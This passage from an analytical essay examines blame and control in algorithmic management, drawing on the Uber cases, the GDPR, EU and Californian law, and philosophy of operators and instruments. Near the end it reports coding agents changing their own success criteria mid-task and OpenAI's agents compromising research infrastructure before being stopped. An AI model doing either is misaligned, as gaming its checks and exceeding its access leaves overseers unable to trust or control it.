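All four contributed to the damage, but only Fay's name is in the approval record. If a careful check takes five minutes, she can do 84 in a seven-hour day, which covers 14% of the assignments. She could have caught this mistake if she had happened to check this assignment, but she couldn't have checked them all. Anyone who investigates afterwards will look at this one assignment and see that she had the power to refuse it.

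The customer will probably claim against the company. In most legal systems, an employer has to pay for damage that its employees carelessly cause at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The company still has to decide whether to discipline anyone, and Fay is the obvious candidate.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the person working closest to it can take the blame despite having had little control, while the technology keeps its good reputation. The title compares that person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

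One of Elish's cases is a crash in Arizona in March 2018, when a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian who was walking her bicycle across the road. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Uber's software failed to recognise the pedestrian. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own automatic braking whenever its software was driving, and that braking would probably have stopped the car in time. Within days, television stations were replaying a video of the driver looking down, and the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

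Police said the driver had been streaming a television show, and federal investigators concluded that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But the investigators also criticised how Uber supervised its drivers, and people are bad at monitoring a machine when they rarely have to intervene. The driver deserved some of the blame, but it is much harder to justify charging only her.

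Rules can assign blame to a person in advance. Elish gives the example of aircraft autopilots, which count as working correctly under certification standards if they give the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then can't cope, the failure can only be counted as the pilot's. A company that records every approved assignment as Fay's decision does much the same, because its records can never show that the software made a bad decision.

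The person nearest to a failure doesn't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and blame fell on the manufacturer. The machine had shown technicians an error message indicating that it had not delivered the dose, so they could tell otherwise only from patients who felt pain. Investigators had also spent months on the causes before the public heard about them. Elish concludes that the nearest person is most likely to become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for the system, right after a highly publicised accident. Her theory may therefore apply less well to an unfair rota or dismissal, which few people outside the company hear about.

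### Is it fair to blame someone with little control?

The case for blaming someone other than Fay is that people deserve blame only for what they could have changed. She had 42 seconds for each approval, so she could change very little. Head office could change her workload and the software's objective, and the supplier could change the predictions, so most of the blame belongs with them.

This argument has to take account of earlier choices. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash but could have chosen not to drive. Fay can't check 600 assignments a day, but she can tell head office so. She shares some responsibility for the arrangement if she never mentioned it, but has a good defence if she did and head office ignored her.

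One objection is that Fay accepted the role and its salary. Pilots accept a similar responsibility. An American regulation that Elish quotes makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, but also the "final authority" on how to operate it. Fay's acceptance would count for more if she had comparable authority and had known what the job involved. If head office raised her workload from 100 approvals to 600 after she started, the job she accepted was different from the one she has now.

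Another objection is that people take more care when they expect blame. Fay might stop reading the assignments altogether if nothing could happen to her. But blame can only improve what she controls. Suppose one assignment in 600 is bad enough to cost a customer $1,000, and a careful check always catches it. Fay prevents an average loss of $140 a day by checking 84 assignments chosen at random. If fear of blame makes her stay an extra hour, she can check 12 more and prevent another $20. Suppose the supplier could also add flood warnings for $10,000 and prevent half of the remaining mistakes. That would cut the remaining loss from $860 a day to $430 and pay for itself in less than a month.

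But head office has little reason to buy the flood warnings if customers bear the losses and Fay takes the blame. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of accidents should generally fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. In this example, that is the company or its supplier.

Designers can't foresee every case. The supplier can't know about one road that floods, but it can expect some of its predictions to be wrong for local reasons and give customers a way to correct them. Designers of AI agents have a stronger excuse, because nobody can list everything an agent might do. Even then, whoever chose to use the agent for work in which mistakes do serious harm is responsible for that choice.

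Blaming people further up can also leave nobody responsible. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's "problem of many hands," in which so many programmers and executives contribute to a system that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Laws usually avoid this by holding the company responsible, whoever inside it made the mistake.

### What the law requires from human review

Four recent laws in the European Union and California deal with human control over automated decisions. They differ in what the person must be able to do, and in whether an employer could comply by having somebody approve decisions without reading them:

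| Law | What it covers | Applies from | Would an unread approval be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with serious effects on people | May 2018 | No, judging by a Dutch appeal ruling |
| Platform Work Directive | Automated management of people who work through platforms | December 2026, where states have passed the necessary laws | Probably not, for decisions such as closing an account |
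| AI Act | High-risk AI, including many systems used to hire, assign or evaluate workers | December 2027 | Possibly, if the approver had the means to intervene |
| California's SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal of employees | July 2027 | Not if the employer relied primarily on the software |

### Uber's two reviewers

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the company must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The article applies to fixed formulas as well as to AI.

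Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. This gives companies a reason to add a human approver, because a decision that a person really makes falls outside the article. When former drivers took Uber to court in Amsterdam over automated dismissals, the judges had to decide how much a person must do for a decision not to count as solely automated.

Uber deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber told the drivers the decision was final, and three of the four messages gave no specific details of what the driver had done. Software had flagged possible fraud, but Uber said two employees on its risk team had to agree before it deactivated anyone. In March 2021 a lower court accepted this as human intervention, according to the case summary in WageIndicator's *March 2021*.

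The lower court had accepted the participation of two employees as sufficient, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found it little more than a symbolic act and wanted evidence that the employees had made a difference. On BDK Advokati's reading, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A company would therefore need to show who signed, what the reviewers examined and what they could have changed.

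The appeal court also rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information drivers needed to understand the decisions. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that in October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day.

In a related case, drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company, wanted information about its "fraud probability score," their "earning profile" and how it allocated trips, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Across the Uber and Ola cases, the appeal court treated ride assignments, price calculations, driver ratings, fraud scores and deactivations as automated decisions, so the rulings reach well beyond dismissal. Nobody could carefully approve each match in a system that makes thousands every few seconds, so a company that keeps such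 a system has to rely on one of the exceptions.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a German agency's credit score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender relied on it heavily when deciding whether to give somebody a contract. The ruling made it harder to avoid Article 22 by having a person act on a score. The same reasoning might apply to a manager who nearly always follows a productivity score, although in the German case one company produced the score and another used it.

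In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers. The fine followed a 2020 complaint by a French human rights group on behalf of more than 170 drivers (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* reports that Uber's systems deactivated drivers when scores based on their behaviour and customer ratings crossed set thresholds, and that Uber didn't tell them the decision was automated. According to Just Auto, Uber has challenged the fine and maintains that people review its decisions and that drivers can appeal. In a separate collective claim, Stichting WIE International argues that Uber's automated pay and ride allocation also violate Article 22 (de Rechtspraak, *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*). No court has yet ruled on that claim.

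### Platforms and high-risk AI in the EU

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their software, and these people must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. A platform may not dismiss or punish them for doing this job. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for an explanation and a review, and the platform must answer a review request in writing within two weeks.

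These duties cover much of what Fay would need to overrule her software, including the freedom to disagree without penalty. The directive doesn't set a minimum time for each case, though a platform that gave each overseer 600 decisions a day would struggle to argue that it employed enough people. The directive wouldn't help Fay herself, because her company is an ordinary employer, not a platform.

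The directive also requires courts to presume that a platform employs someone if the facts show that it directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Those facts include its use of automated monitoring and decision-making, as The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains. A platform therefore can't avoid being an employer by having software direct the work.

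EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline (444, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, 2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of them, and about ten countries had finished consultations or published plans. In late November, eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft (Human Rights Watch, *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections*, 2026). The researcher Silvia Rainone warned that the Czech government might use the directive to weaken protections elsewhere in labour law (Europinione, *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma*, 2026).

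The European Commission can sue countries that miss the deadline, and judges can fine them. In the meantime, a courier in Germany generally can't enforce the directive against a private platform, because a directive binds governments, not companies. The GDPR applies directly, so the courier can still use its Article 22.

The EU's AI Act covers ordinary employers as well. It classes AI as high-risk if employers use it to recruit, dismiss or evaluate people, or to allocate tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Employers must assign this oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

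These duties concern what the overseer is able to do. The Act doesn't generally require her to examine each decision, so an employer might comply even if a capable manager approved some decisions without reading them. The Act also covers some systems but not similar ones. Fay's software might not count as high-risk because it assigns jobs by travel time. The call centre's formula uses agents' behaviour to distribute calls, but it is fixed arithmetic, so it is probably not AI under the Act. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

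### California's rule on dismissals

California's governor signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. From July 2027, an employer may not rely *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies *primarily* on one, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. The employer can't use the system's output if that person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). The employer must also tell the employee in writing that software was the primary basis for the decision and name someone to contact. The employee may ask for a description of the data the system used about them.

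A fairly shallow review might satisfy this rule, though a signature alone would not. The version that a California Legislature committee analysed in April 2026 required an "independent investigation," but under the enacted text, the reviewer may corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. If the call centre wanted to dismiss Eli over his score, a reviewer could check the score against the call records and approve the dismissal. She could also find the score misleading because he had received the difficult calls, but only if she knew he had received them and thought it mattered. The law doesn't require her to have any particular training or amount of time.

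An employer might also argue that it didn't rely primarily on the software. The statute doesn't define the phrase, and The National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) predicts litigation over it. But once someone shows that an employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

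The penalty is $500 for each violation. If a proper review takes $60 of a manager's time, an employer that cares only about this penalty would save money by skipping reviews unless it expects to get caught more than 12% of the time. Courts can add punitive damages and legal fees, which makes skipping reviews riskier. The bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that an earlier draft let workers sue for damages themselves. The final law leaves enforcement to the state's labor commissioner and public prosecutors.

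California's law is narrower than a bill the governor vetoed in 2025, which would also have covered hiring, promotions and job assignments, according to The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). The law therefore still allows an employer to let software cut someone's shifts without human review, if the cut doesn't count as discipline. Legislators also removed protections for gig workers (ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026)).

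### Who is the employer when an AI agent hires?

An AI agent can interview applicants and offer them a job, but it can't be their employer. An employer must be able to own money, owe wages and appear in court. Major legal systems give these capacities to people and to organisations such as companies, but not to software. When Luna hired staff for Andon Market, the employer was Andon Labs.

SB 947 defines an employer as a *person* who employs others or controls their wages, hours or working conditions, directly, indirectly or through somebody else. If a company puts an AI agent in charge of setting wages, the company still controls them. An AI agent also isn't an agent in the traditional legal sense, because a legal agent is a person who acts on another's behalf and can be liable for exceeding their authority.

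Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which California and nearly every other American state have adopted in some form, two programs can form a contract even if nobody reviewed what they did, and the contract binds the people or companies that used the programs. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024 after Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a discount. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

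The same approach would make Ivo responsible for paying the photographer his agent found through a marketplace such as RentAHuman. The outcome is less clear if he told the agent to offer $20 and it offered $200. A court would probably hold him to the higher price if the photographer had no reason to suspect a mistake, but there are few rulings on agents that depart from their instructions. In practice, the photographer may have trouble finding out that Ivo exists. A marketplace could solve this by verifying who is behind each account and giving that name to anyone who accepts a task.

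Legislatures could change the law to let AI systems be employers, since companies aren't human and can be employers. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but in 2020 it concluded that AI systems didn't need legal personality. Such a status could leave workers worse off. If Luna had been the legal employer and had run out of money, its staff might have had nobody to sue for their wages, because Luna would have borne the liability instead of Andon Labs.

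### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), his survey of 40 such policies, found two flaws. The first is that people generally can't do the checking the policies expect of them. Hindi's *Green* (2025) points out that overseers often have tight schedules and many cases to review. The second flaw, which follows from the first, is that the promise of human oversight makes a faulty system look acceptable. An agency may then adopt software it would otherwise have rejected, and both the agency and the supplier can blame the overseer when the software fails.

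Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review these justifications before the agency adopts the system. This would put most of the burden on the institution, which is also to blame according to the argument about control. Private employers don't answer to the public in the same way, so a regulator or the workers' representatives would have to review their justifications.

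Defenders of oversight rules can reply that Green's criticism applies mainly to vague rules. Recruiters and judges often made things worse by overruling software, but a law can require the training, time and information that reviewers lack. The Platform Work Directive includes some of these requirements. It also requires platforms to evaluate their systems' effects on people at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. The Amsterdam appeal ruling shows that a court can tell a real review from a nominal one. But the ruling came years after the drivers lost their accounts, and the directive is too new for anyone to know whether its more detailed duties work better.

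Employers could test how many bad assignments a reviewer catches. Suppose Fay's company secretly adds five deliberately bad assignments to her 600 each day and keeps them from reaching technicians. After 20 days she has seen 100 of them. If she has caught about 14, she stops roughly one bad assignment in seven. At five minutes each, checking all 600 would take 50 hours a day, or eight people in Fay's job. Head office might not want to pay for that, but after the test it could no longer claim that Fay checks every assignment.

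## Operator and instrument: does the distinction still hold?

An operator sets the goals and can correct how others pursue them, while an instrument carries out goals it did not set. Philosophers have applied the word "instrument" to people since antiquity. If Fay catches only one planted error in seven, she might be better described as part of the dispatch software, along with Ana, Ben and Cho, who drive wherever it sends them, than as its operator.

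### Aristotle's shuttle and Marx's factory

In *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle distinguishes lifeless instruments from living ones. For a ship's pilot, the rudder is a lifeless instrument and the look-out man is a living one. Aristotle counted slaves among the living instruments, and one English translation uses the phrase "an animated instrument" for a slave. He thought that people who can foresee with the mind should rule those who can only carry out the plan with the body. He was defending slavery, which some of his contemporaries already considered contrary to nature. His defence has no merit, but the words "operator" and "instrument" still suggest the same split between a party that plans and one that carries out the plan.

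Aristotle also wrote that if a shuttle could weave without a hand to guide it, masters would not need slaves. In an Amazon warehouse the opposite has happened, because software has taken over much of the planning while the picker still fetches the goods by hand. Masters in Aristotle's time also delegated planning. Those who could afford stewards left them to run the household and spent their own time on philosophy or politics, and Aristotle did not think this made them any less the masters.

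In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx wrote that a worker in a craft uses a tool, but "in the factory, the machine makes use of him." The craftsman's hand moves the tool, whereas the factory worker has to follow the machine's movements, at a speed set by the employer. One type of spindle in English cotton mills turned 5,000 times a minute in 1839 and 6,000 in 1862, so the people who minded it had to keep up with a faster machine, much as a new objective sent Ana to a different job.

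Marx found two descriptions of the factory in the work of Andrew Ure, who admired factories. In one, workers cooperate to tend a system of machines. In the other, the factory is "a vast automaton" whose mechanical and human organs are all subordinate to a central moving force. Marx thought that workers could tend machines and remain in charge of them wherever people use machinery on a large scale, but that when capitalists use it, workers become organs of the automaton and the owner controls them through the machines.

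### The reversal argument

Somebody who thinks that software has now taken over the owner's role as well might argue like this:

1. An operator selects what people do and can correct it.
2. In a decision loop, the system selects each worker's next act.
3. The people formally in charge cannot correct it in practice.
4. Anyone who carries out acts that another party selected, without the power to correct them, is that party's instrument.

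Therefore the system is the operator, and the people are its instruments.

This argument has a gap even if all four premises are true. The fact that managers can't correct the system doesn't mean the system has taken over the job of correcting. A lorry rolling downhill with nobody in the cab isn't driving itself. A defender could reply that allocation software does make corrections, since it adjusts its predictions after each trip and sends somebody else when a technician falls behind. But these corrections serve an objective that people gave it.

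Defining an operator as whoever selects the acts overlooks whoever sets the goal. A driver who lets a navigation app select every turn has still chosen the destination. Similarly, head office sets the goal when it decides whether the dispatch software should minimise total travel time or the longest trip.

Ends and acts are not always easy to separate, though. When the software minimised the longest trip, two assignments tied at nine minutes, and the tie-breaking rule determined whether Ben or Cho went to job 1. A vaguer objective leaves much more undecided. Andon Labs told Luna to make a profit, and Luna then chose what to sell, what to pay and how many late arrivals would earn a warning. Andon Labs saw these choices as means, but for the employees Luna's attendance policy was one of the standards their work had to meet. The distinction between acts and ends is therefore a stronger reply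 when the objective is precise than when an AI agent has a broad goal.

The claim that the system selects each worker's next act is roughly true of the picker but needs qualifying. Alibaba's packers sometimes departed from their instructions, and some Uber drivers found ways to avoid requests. Software that names a task also leaves the worker to work out how to do it. Still, refusing an act is different from selecting one. If Cho turns down job 3, the software picks her next job too. The packers also followed their instructions for the great majority of packages.

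Whether the people in charge can correct the system depends on the organisation and on whether they want to correct a single decision or the rule behind it. Fay misses most bad assignments, but head office may be able to change the objective in an afternoon. A company can plant errors to measure how well it corrects single decisions. To measure how well it corrects the rule, it could request a change and time how long it takes to affect the technicians' assignments. Suppose the supplier needs three working days. At 600 assignments a day, the software will issue 1,800 under the old objective. If a fifth of them would have been different under the new one, 360 trips will go against head office's wishes. That is a nuisance, but a small one compared with the two years UMass Memorial Health expected to need to replace Kronos.

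The premise about instruments is true if "instrument" is used only in the sense defined above. Ana works toward ends she did not set, as nearly every employee does for part of the day. But Aristotle's look-out man was useful to the pilot because he had eyes and judgement of his own. Unlike a scanner, Ana can see that a road has flooded, has interests that a bad shift can harm, and can resign. The power to resign is worth more to some people than to others. Felix Carson disliked working for Luna but stayed because he needed the job.

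Kant's rule that we should never treat people *merely* as means allows a person to serve somebody's ends without being only an instrument. Even in the hours when Ana is only an instrument, we haven't established whose. If head office chose the objective, she and the software may both be head office's instruments.

### A dispatcher who gives the same orders

Suppose the company replaces the software with a dispatcher, Jill, who sends every technician exactly where the software would have. Jill now selects each technician's next act, but hardly anyone would call her the company's operator and the technicians her instruments, because she works for head office just as they do. If selecting the acts doesn't make Jill the operator, it doesn't make the software the operator either.

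A defender of the reversal could answer that the list of assignments doesn't show everything Jill contributes. Ana can phone her about the flooded road, and Jill can send her somewhere else. Jill might also refuse to send anybody into a building with a gas leak. But then her orders would no longer match the software's. They match only on days when nobody has an objection that would change Jill's orders but not the software's.

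The important difference is what would happen if somebody objected. A company can make software respond to some objections, for instance by letting Ana report the flood and having the program redo the assignments. It can also forbid Jill to change anything, in which case the technicians would talk to a person on the phone but have no more influence than before.

Alibaba's pickers found the process less fair when a person seemed to be assigning their lists, although the same algorithm assigned them either way. People may care who appears to direct them even when the orders are the same, and they don't always prefer a person.

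### An objective nobody can change

In another version of the company, the engineer who set up the software has retired, the supplier has gone out of business, and nobody remembers how to change the objective. The software still minimises total travel time. Head office, Fay and the technicians would all now prefer to minimise the longest trip, which would send Ana to job 3, but the software keeps sending her to job 2.

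This is probably the best case for saying that the relation has reversed, since everyone serves an objective that nobody can correct. Yet people, not the software, chose that objective years ago, and nobody wants it any more. Like the lorry, the company no longer has an operator.

How bad this is depends on the result of the withdrawal test. If replacing the software with a printed list would add only four minutes of travel, the company can switch the software off tomorrow, so it keeps a crude kind of control. If switching it off would bankrupt the company within a week, the off switch is of little use. Most companies would be somewhere in between. They could pay programmers to build a replacement over several months, and would then be the operator again.

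The answer would be different if the software could revise its own objective. Suppose it found that customer ratings predict profit and began to maximise ratings without being asked. It would then meet the definition of an operator, because it would be both setting ends and correcting how people pursued them. Something like this already happens on a small scale. Some of the coding agents that Park and colleagues studied changed the criteria for success partway through a task, and their developers could reverse the change only if they noticed it.

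### The software as the employer's instrument

Marx would probably have told the technicians to look beyond the software to how their employer uses it. He thought the Luddites, who destroyed machines in English manufacturing districts in the early nineteenth century, had attacked the wrong target. In his account, workers needed time and experience to distinguish "between machinery and its employment by capital." Labour process theory, a school of research that grew out of this part of *Capital*, studies how employers control work. Harry Braverman, its best-known author, argued in 1974 that managers separate the planning of work from its execution, so that they keep the knowledge and the workers follow instructions. On this view, algorithmic management continues that separation with better equipment.

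The best evidence that the equipment is still the employer's instrument is that its features tend to suit the employer, who could change them. Uber and Lyft, for example, could have stopped counting drivers' refusals. Marx cites the engineer James Nasmyth, who introduced self-acting machine tools after long strikes in 1851. Nasmyth testified that he had cut his workforce of grown men from 1,500 to 750 and considerably increased his profits. The machines changed what the remaining workers did all day, but Nasmyth was still in charge of the machines.

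The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a similar conclusion, without Marx's politics, in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and expect it to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. They also expect more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI. Engineers can exercise this control without a person watching every act, by limiting what a system can access, monitoring it for odd behaviour and building in ways to shut it down. By this standard, Fay's 42 seconds per approval are evidence that her company chose a poor form of control, not that a better one is impossible.

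*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, calls the view of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong", particularly if it implies that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. Both sides can cite an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI stopped its agents, but only after they had compromised its research infrastructure.

Marx himself raises another difficulty elsewhere in *Capital*, where he argues that competition forces the laws of capitalist production on every individual capitalist. A mill owner who ran his spindles slower might have lost his customers to a faster mill. If so, the owner can choose among machines but has less choice about what to use them for.

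### Reverse centaurs and gradual disempowerment

Cory Doctorow, a science fiction writer and activist, has popularised the term "reverse centaur" to describe people in the picker's position. In *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, he defines a centaur as a person assisted by a machine, and a reverse centaur as a machine that uses a person as its assistant.

Doctorow illustrates the difference with two writers, himself and a freelancer. He once wanted to quote a remark from a podcast but couldn't remember where he had heard it, so he ran 30 hours of audio through a transcription model on his laptop, searched the text and checked the quotation against the recording. The freelancer produced nearly all of a 64-page summer supplement, including a reading list with books that did not exist. Lists like these used to occupy a team of interns, an experienced editor and fact-checkers.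 Doctorow argues that nobody could do all that work alone without AI, and that the freelancer's real job was to take the blame for the AI's mistakes. Both writers used AI, but only Doctorow could decide when to use it and when to discard the result.

In a later speech, published as Pluralistic's *The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Criticizing AI*, Cory Doctorow describes an Amazon delivery driver under constant camera surveillance as "a peripheral for a van". He also compares two hospitals. One gives its radiologists an AI second opinion and accepts that each will read 98 X-rays a day instead of 100, because they will sometimes take a second look at one. The other fires nine in ten of its radiologists and has the rest oversee the AI. If the number of X-rays stayed the same, each remaining radiologist would have 1,000 a day, or less than 29 seconds per X-ray in an eight-hour shift. The publisher's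 description of his book, in Progressive Geographies' *Cory Doctorow, The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Life After AI* (2026), extends the idea to warehouse workers and to programmers who review impossible amounts of code.

These vivid cases come from a polemic and can't show how common the condition is. Doctorow also argues that bugs in AI-written code are especially hard for reviewers to spot. That may be true, but He and colleagues saw no obvious drop in quality at a company that had cut back on human review.

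The reverse centaur also only partly reverses the roles of operator and instrument. Doctorow repeatedly asks whom a technology serves and whom it is used on, and he usually answers that it serves the boss. An Amazon delivery van may direct its driver, but Amazon sends the van out. His position is therefore closer to Marx's than the image of a machine's head on a human body suggests.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the bosses could lose control too. In their view, economies and states serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Firms have to pay workers, who spend the money on things they want. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of GDP. If AI did the work instead, firms would have less reason to provide what people want, even if no AI system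 tried to seize power.

Competition drives the process inside companies. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to lose to firms that hand control to AI. AI systems would also work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee them closely. Employers would stop training people for tasks they expected to automate, so fewer people would be able to check the results. None of this requires one very capable system. In *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter points out that chief executives could defer to many narrow tools, each for a different kind of decision.

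The repair company example shows when competition would have this effect. Checking all 600 assignments carefully takes 50 hours a day, which costs $2,000 at $40 an hour. Suppose it prevents one loss of $5,000 a day. If the company has to pay for its mistakes, it gains $3,000 a day by checking, and a rival that doesn't check will fall behind. If the customers bear the losses and can't tell the two companies apart, the company that checks is $2,000 a day worse off than its rival. Competition therefore discourages oversight when someone other than the company pays for its mistakes, but the law can change who pays.

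Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a society sliding into catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He argues that all the feedback loops it describes make matters worse. He expects conflict and organised resistance to redirect the process, though he doesn't claim to know where it would go. The drivers who took Uber to court and the legislators who passed California's SB 947 are the sort of opposition he has in mind. Kulveit and colleagues consider this objection and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence both governments and public opinion.

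Marx's history of the ribbon loom partly supports each side. The loom could weave several ribbons at once, and weavers across Europe rioted against it. Leiden's town council prohibited it, Hamburg's senate had it burnt in public, and an imperial edict banned it throughout Germany in 1685. Saxony did not openly allow it until 1765. Resistance delayed the loom there for 80 years, longer than a weaver's working life, but did not prevent its eventual adoption.

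The picker's condition also differs from the one Kulveit and colleagues fear in *Gradual Disempowerment*, where people lose influence because nobody needs their work. Amazon directs the picker closely because it still needs somebody to fetch the goods, and this gives her and her coworkers some leverage if they act together. A company could move its workers from her condition to the one in the paper by buying better robots, without changing who sets the objective.

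### People and tools as a single system

These arguments all assume that we can separate the people from the tools before asking who uses whom. Some researchers reject that assumption. In a 1994 essay, the French sociologist Bruno Latour discussed the dispute over whether guns kill people or people kill people. He argued that both slogans are wrong because a person holding a gun is a new kind of actor, with possibilities that neither the person nor the gun had alone. For example, someone who meant only to frighten an enemy may end up shooting him.

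The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins provided some of the best evidence for this approach in *Cognition in the Wild*, his 1995 study of navigation on a US Navy ship. Some sailors took bearings on landmarks, others recorded and plotted them, and the ship's position came from the combined work of people, instruments and charts. When the gyrocompass failed as the ship was entering a harbour, the team had to correct every bearing by hand. Over a few dozen calculations, the sailors settled into an efficient way of dividing the arithmetic that nobody had designed.

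Wanda Orlikowski, who studies technology in organisations, made a similar point in 2007 about a small investment firm that gave its staff BlackBerry phones. Messages arrived at all hours, people answered them, and colleagues came to expect an answer. The staff ended up working in the evenings, though no one had ordered them to. It is hard to say whether the phones or the people were responsible, because the habit depended on both.

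This approach explains how work gets done better than it explains who should answer for it. Ure also described people and machines as organs of one "vast automaton", and Marx objected that this described the factory under a particular kind of ownership. A picker, her scanner and the routing software may well form one system for getting an item into a box, but only the picker gets a sore back, and anyone who wants her target lowered has to find out who can change it. Latour's followers can reply that they don't deny these differences but want to trace how they arise instead of assuming them. If so, their work helps locate control within a system, and "operator" and "instrument" are still useful words for what they find.

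### What people want to keep when they delegate

It may be better to keep the distinction and apply it to one function at a time. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, separate four things that a person might hand to an AI agent or keep. *Execution* is how much of the task the agent performs. *Collaboration* is how far the person stays involved. *Leadership* is how much the agent directs the activity. *Authority* is whether important actions remain subject to a person's approval, review or override. They argue that these "need not move together". For example, when an agent writes code for Gita, she hands over nearly all the execution but keeps the authority to reject the code.

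The evidence is a survey of 289 American adults, conducted between April and July 2026. Each person considered nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life such as travel, health, finance and work, which produced 2,601 answers. When asked how much of a task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, people chose "the entire amount" 15% of the time and "none" 16% of the time. They chose complete automation in 11% of answers about work, compared with 25% of answers about communication tasks such as translation.

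After adjusting for trust and other factors, Wheeler and colleagues found that people who thought a task needed more collaboration did not tend to want less automation. This suggests that collaboration and automation are not opposite ends of one scale. People who wanted the AI to take more of a lead tended to want more automation.

Most of the evidence about authority comes from written answers. People who wanted at least some automation described how they wanted the AI to do the task, and one researcher sorted the 2,156 usable answers by theme. About 66% asked for help or collaboration, 48% asked the AI to carry out the task, and 26% asked for both. A typical request was for an agent that would find suitable appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Others wanted to review major changes or see proof that an agent had cancelled a subscription. Wheeler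 and colleagues call this arrangement *bounded autonomy*.

People explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override in only 8.8% of the answers. The other 91% weren't necessarily willing to give it up, because the question didn't mention authority and many people may have taken that right for granted. The figure is also a weak basis for saying that most people want bounded autonomy. A later survey could ask about authority directly, on the same kind of scale as the questions about automation and leadership.

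The participants knew AI well, mostly liked it, and were imagining agents that would work for them. But pickers and couriers work with a system somebody else chose, and they can't decide when it has to ask. Wheeler and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shao and co-authors that comes closer to the workplace, covering 844 tasks in 104 American occupations. Workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human control than experts considered necessary. But this study too was about AI that would share a worker's tasks, not software that would assign them.

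### Three questions for three workplaces

To apply the distinction by function, we can ask of any workplace who sets the ends, who picks the next act, and who can stop it. The answers differ considerably between the Amazon warehouse, Gita's software team and Andon Market:

| | Who sets the ends? | Who picks the next act? | Who can stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse picker | Amazon's management | The software, about once a minute | Management can change the system; a picker can refuse or leave |
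| Code reviewer | Gita for her own agents, colleagues for theirs, the company for total output | The agents within a task; Gita within her queue | Gita can reject a change or halt her agents |
| Andon Market employee | Andon Labs sets the goal of profit; Luna sets many goals beneath it | Luna for shifts and instructions; the employee for the rest | Andon Labs can overrule Luna |

The warehouse fits Marx's chain best. Software assigns the picker's next task, but Amazon chose the software's objectives and can replace the software. The software is always an instrument, and the picker is also one for much of her shift.

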